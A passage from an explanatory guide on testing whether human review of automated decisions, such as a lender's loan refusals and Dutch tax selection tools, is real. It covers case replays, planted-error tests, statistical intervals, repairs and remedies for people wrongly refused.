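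Asking reviewers what they think they are reviewing is also important. The Dutch tax administration's plan for testing its selection tools relied heavily on whether an official can judge that the software correctly selected a case. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected to this in February 2026 in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*. Its own test, much like the ICO's, is whether the official has the competence, information and power to change the final decision.

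For example, software may select a tax return because its medical deductions are high for the person's income. An official can confirm that the deductions are high, and that the selection was therefore correct, without considering whether the person really had those costs. If she then disallows the deductions, she has reviewed the selection but not the decision.

People work more carefully when watched, so sitting beside a reviewer can establish that she could have found the relevant facts last month, but not that she looked for them.

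### Running cases again with the rule switched off

None of these tests shows what would have happened to the 2,000 people the rules engine refused without a referral. To find out, the auditor can rerun their applications in a separate copy of the system with the threshold rule switched off. The copy must not be able to send letters or update credit files.

The first run involves only software. Some applicants will be refused anyway because they also fail another rule, such as proof of identity. For the rest, the threshold alone prevented a human review.

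The lender then gives underwriters a random sample of these files and hides the score and the original result. Suppose the threshold alone decided all 2,000 files, and the underwriters approve 24 of a sample of 200. That is 12%, or about 240 people a month. Because the sample is small, the true share could reasonably be from about 8% to 17%, or roughly 165 to 345 people.

This measures how often underwriters disagree with the rule, not how often the rule is wrong. Some of the 24 might not have repaid their loans. To check how reliable the underwriters are, the lender can give each file to two of them without telling either what the other decided. This is a parallel form of what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. If the underwriters often disagree with each other, their disagreement with the rule is weaker evidence that the rule is wrong.

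The same method can test whether a score influences decisions in cases that people do review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having a reviewer decide several cases before the algorithm provides its result, then comparing the reviewer's decisions with the algorithm's results. If an underwriter approves 60% of a random set of files without the score but only 45% of a similar set with it, the score is affecting her decisions, though this comparison doesn't show whether it improves them.

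Reviewers who see only cases that software has selected can also become harsher, as the visa officers might. The Dutch study *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* describes an organisation that adds randomly chosen files to the selected ones for this reason. The study covers risk selection in public bodies, mostly by simple decision trees without AI.

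A replay uses the file as it was, so it can't include the payslip an applicant would have sent if asked. It may therefore underestimate how many refusals a real review would have changed.

### Planting cases with known errors

Airport security tests attention more directly. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a realistic but fictional weapon or other threat into the X-ray images of luggage, and the screener immediately learns whether she found or missed it. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation regularly introduces misleading data or false algorithmic results that reviewers should notice and reject.

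Suppose the lender puts 60 invented applications into the underwriters' queue over three months. Each has a proposed refusal that is wrong because of an error in the file. The underwriters catch 21 of the wrong refusals, so the estimated detection rate is 35%.

With only 60 cases, luck considerably affects the result. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 48%. If the lender repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Even at the upper end, reviewers miss more than half of the errors. With 240 cases and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 29% to 41%. The calculation assumes that one result doesn't affect another, so the real uncertainty is greater if, say, a single underwriter handled half of the cases.

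The type of error matters as much as the total:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point in the rent | 20 | 15 |
| Address missing because it is legally protected | 20 | 6 |
| One of two monthly pay dates missed | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 21 |

The first two resemble examples in the Dutch guide, which mentions a misplaced comma that looks like fraud and an address field that is empty for a good reason. The last is the error that halved the income of the woman who wanted to replace her car. If underwriters never catch it, the most likely explanation is that their screen shows monthly income but not the bank transactions behind it. Training or disciplining them would not fix that. The EDPS similarly advises organisations to look for the cause of a missed error in the system's design before blaming the operator.

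The lender should also plant files in which the refusal is correct. If underwriters reverse 21 of 60 wrong refusals and 20 of 60 correct ones, they can't tell the two apart.

Planted cases help to estimate how many real errors remain. If underwriters corrected 20 wrong refusals last month and catch 35% of such errors, there were about 57 in total, and about 37 remain. With the interval of 24% to 48%, the number remaining could be roughly 22 to 63. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones and occur in the same proportions. Testers tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, but the most harmful ones may be those nobody has thought of. Sixty cases are also too few to compare seven underwriters, who would get eight or nine each.

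### Keeping planted cases away from real people

The lender should never introduce an error into a real applicant's file, even if it intends to correct the file that evening, because the nightly job might run before the correction. Testing with invented applicants is safer, but it requires several precautions.

Each test case needs a hidden marker that is recognised by the systems that send letters, handle payments and report to credit reference agencies. The lender should test the marker on a single case before it plants the rest. It must also check that the invented name, birth date and address don't belong to anyone, or a search at a credit reference agency could be recorded on a stranger's file. Afterwards, it should remove the cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to train the next model.

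The test also makes real applicants wait longer, because 60 planted files at 32 minutes each take up 32 hours of the underwriters' time. The lender can schedule extra staff for those hours or spread the cases over a quarter. It should tell underwriters beforehand that it plants cases, without saying when, and explain afterwards what they missed. If they first learn of the test from a disciplinary letter, they may start reversing refusals just to protect themselves.

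The Dutch guide also suggests tracking complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. This takes little effort and doesn't affect anyone's queue, but it misses people who don't complain.

### Matching the repair to the fault

If the tests reveal a fault, the repair should change the step that caused it. More training for underwriters, for example, won't stop a batch job from sending letters at 2 a.m. before anyone has reviewed them.

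| Fault | Repair | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Letters leave before the review is finished | Hold every adverse result until a named person releases it | Staff release the whole list at once |
| A timer refuses cases that nobody opened | Escalate overdue cases, with no automatic refusal at any level | The manager's queue overflows as well |
| Staff confirm refusals in bulk | Remove "select all" for refusals and keep it for approvals | Staff click through the files one by one |
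| A batch job restores the old result | Lock the reviewer's result against changes by other programs | A locked mistake survives later corrections |
| Nobody can review the cases properly | Declare the decision automated and supply the legal safeguards | Too few staff handle the objections |

Escalation can help with a handful of overdue cases but not with 900 a month. A manager who spent 13 minutes on each would have about 43 to review every working day, which would take more than nine hours a day. The lender would have to hire underwriters or accept fewer applications. If it does neither, applicants wait longer, which can harm those who need the money now as much as a refusal would. It should at least tell applicants about the delay so they can apply elsewhere.

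A lock on an override should stop programs from changing the result, but an underwriter must still be able to reopen it and record why, for example if the applicant later sends in a corrected payslip. The lender must also correct the wrong value in the system it came from. Otherwise the loan stays approved, but the same error lowers the applicant's score when they apply for an overdraft.

Removing bulk denial slows each refusal but doesn't ensure that anyone reads the file, so the lender should repeat the timing test a month later. After any other repair, it should rerun the test that found the fault, using new planted cases if staff have seen the old ones.

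For some decisions, the most honest fix is to stop claiming that a person makes them. The EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. If its underwriters can't give 4,000 refusals a month real attention, the lender could tell applicants that software decides and offer them an explanation, a chance to respond and a review by a person with enough time. Applicants would then gain rights that the token review had denied them. The lender can test these later reviews in the same way, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers most of its guide relevant to them.

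Not every organisation can declare its decisions automated. A Californian health insurer can't do so for medical denials, because state law requires a clinician to decide them. An authority that "may" act under its statute still has to exercise its discretion. A general Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions, but the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, points out that the law lacks the protective measures the GDPR requires. The Dutch tax administration must therefore check, for each automated process, whether administrative law and the rest of the GDPR protect people well enough. If they don't, parliament has to pass specific legislation.

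The tax administration planned to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and repair any faults afterwards. Testing them all first helps to set priorities, but a faulty tool can keep affecting people until it is repaired. An organisation that finds a serious fault early can immediately suspend adverse results from that tool and design the permanent repair later.

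### People refused before the repair

A repair protects future applicants, but for those already affected, the organisation first has to stop the harm from growing by pausing deductions, lifting blocks on new applications and telling debt collectors to wait. It should also suspend routine log deletion, since it will need the logs to find these people.

The organisation then has to use the test results to search for the people affected, instead of waiting for complaints. At the lender, 640 of the month's 4,000 refusals passed the timing tests for a possible review, so the other 3,360 need attention, along with the 20 people whose approvals a sync had undone. Those 20 should come first, because an underwriter has already approved them and the lender only has to honour the result. At that rate, a fault that lasted a year could involve some 40,000 people. The EDPS warns that when an organisation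 reviews only a sample of decisions, errors in the others can go unnoticed. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a fault, but the organisation should not use it to choose who gets a remedy.

The right remedy depends on the fault. If the software used a wrong fact, such as counting only half an applicant's income, the lender can recalculate every affected score and write to those whose result changes. If the only fault is that nobody considered the case, the person needs a proper review rather than a new calculation. The reviewer should not have seen the earlier result, and the person should have a chance to add information. Many will be refused again, because a refusal can be correct even if nobody reviewed it. A public body that failed to exercise a discretion should reconsider even the cases in which its figures were right.

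The lender also has to trace what followed from the refusal. It may have reported the refusal to a credit reference agency or used it to turn down an overdraft. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks the Dutch tax administration to look for similar effects, for example when selection for a check in one year leads to selection in later years, or when officials share a risk profile with another authority. Copies stay unchanged when the lender corrects the original record, so it has to ask every recipient to correct theirs and then confirm that they did.

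Reconsidering a refusal doesn't repair every loss. A woman who was refused £6,000 for a car in March may have lost her job in April because she couldn't get to work, and an offer in December to reconsider her application is of little use to her. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach, including distress, but they normally have to claim it. An organisation that already knows whom it harmed can offer payment without waiting for a claim. Its letter should explain what went wrong and what the person can do about it, and if the letter is returned, the organisation should look for a newer address. People who have moved since the refusal are also the most likely to have missed the original deadline to object.
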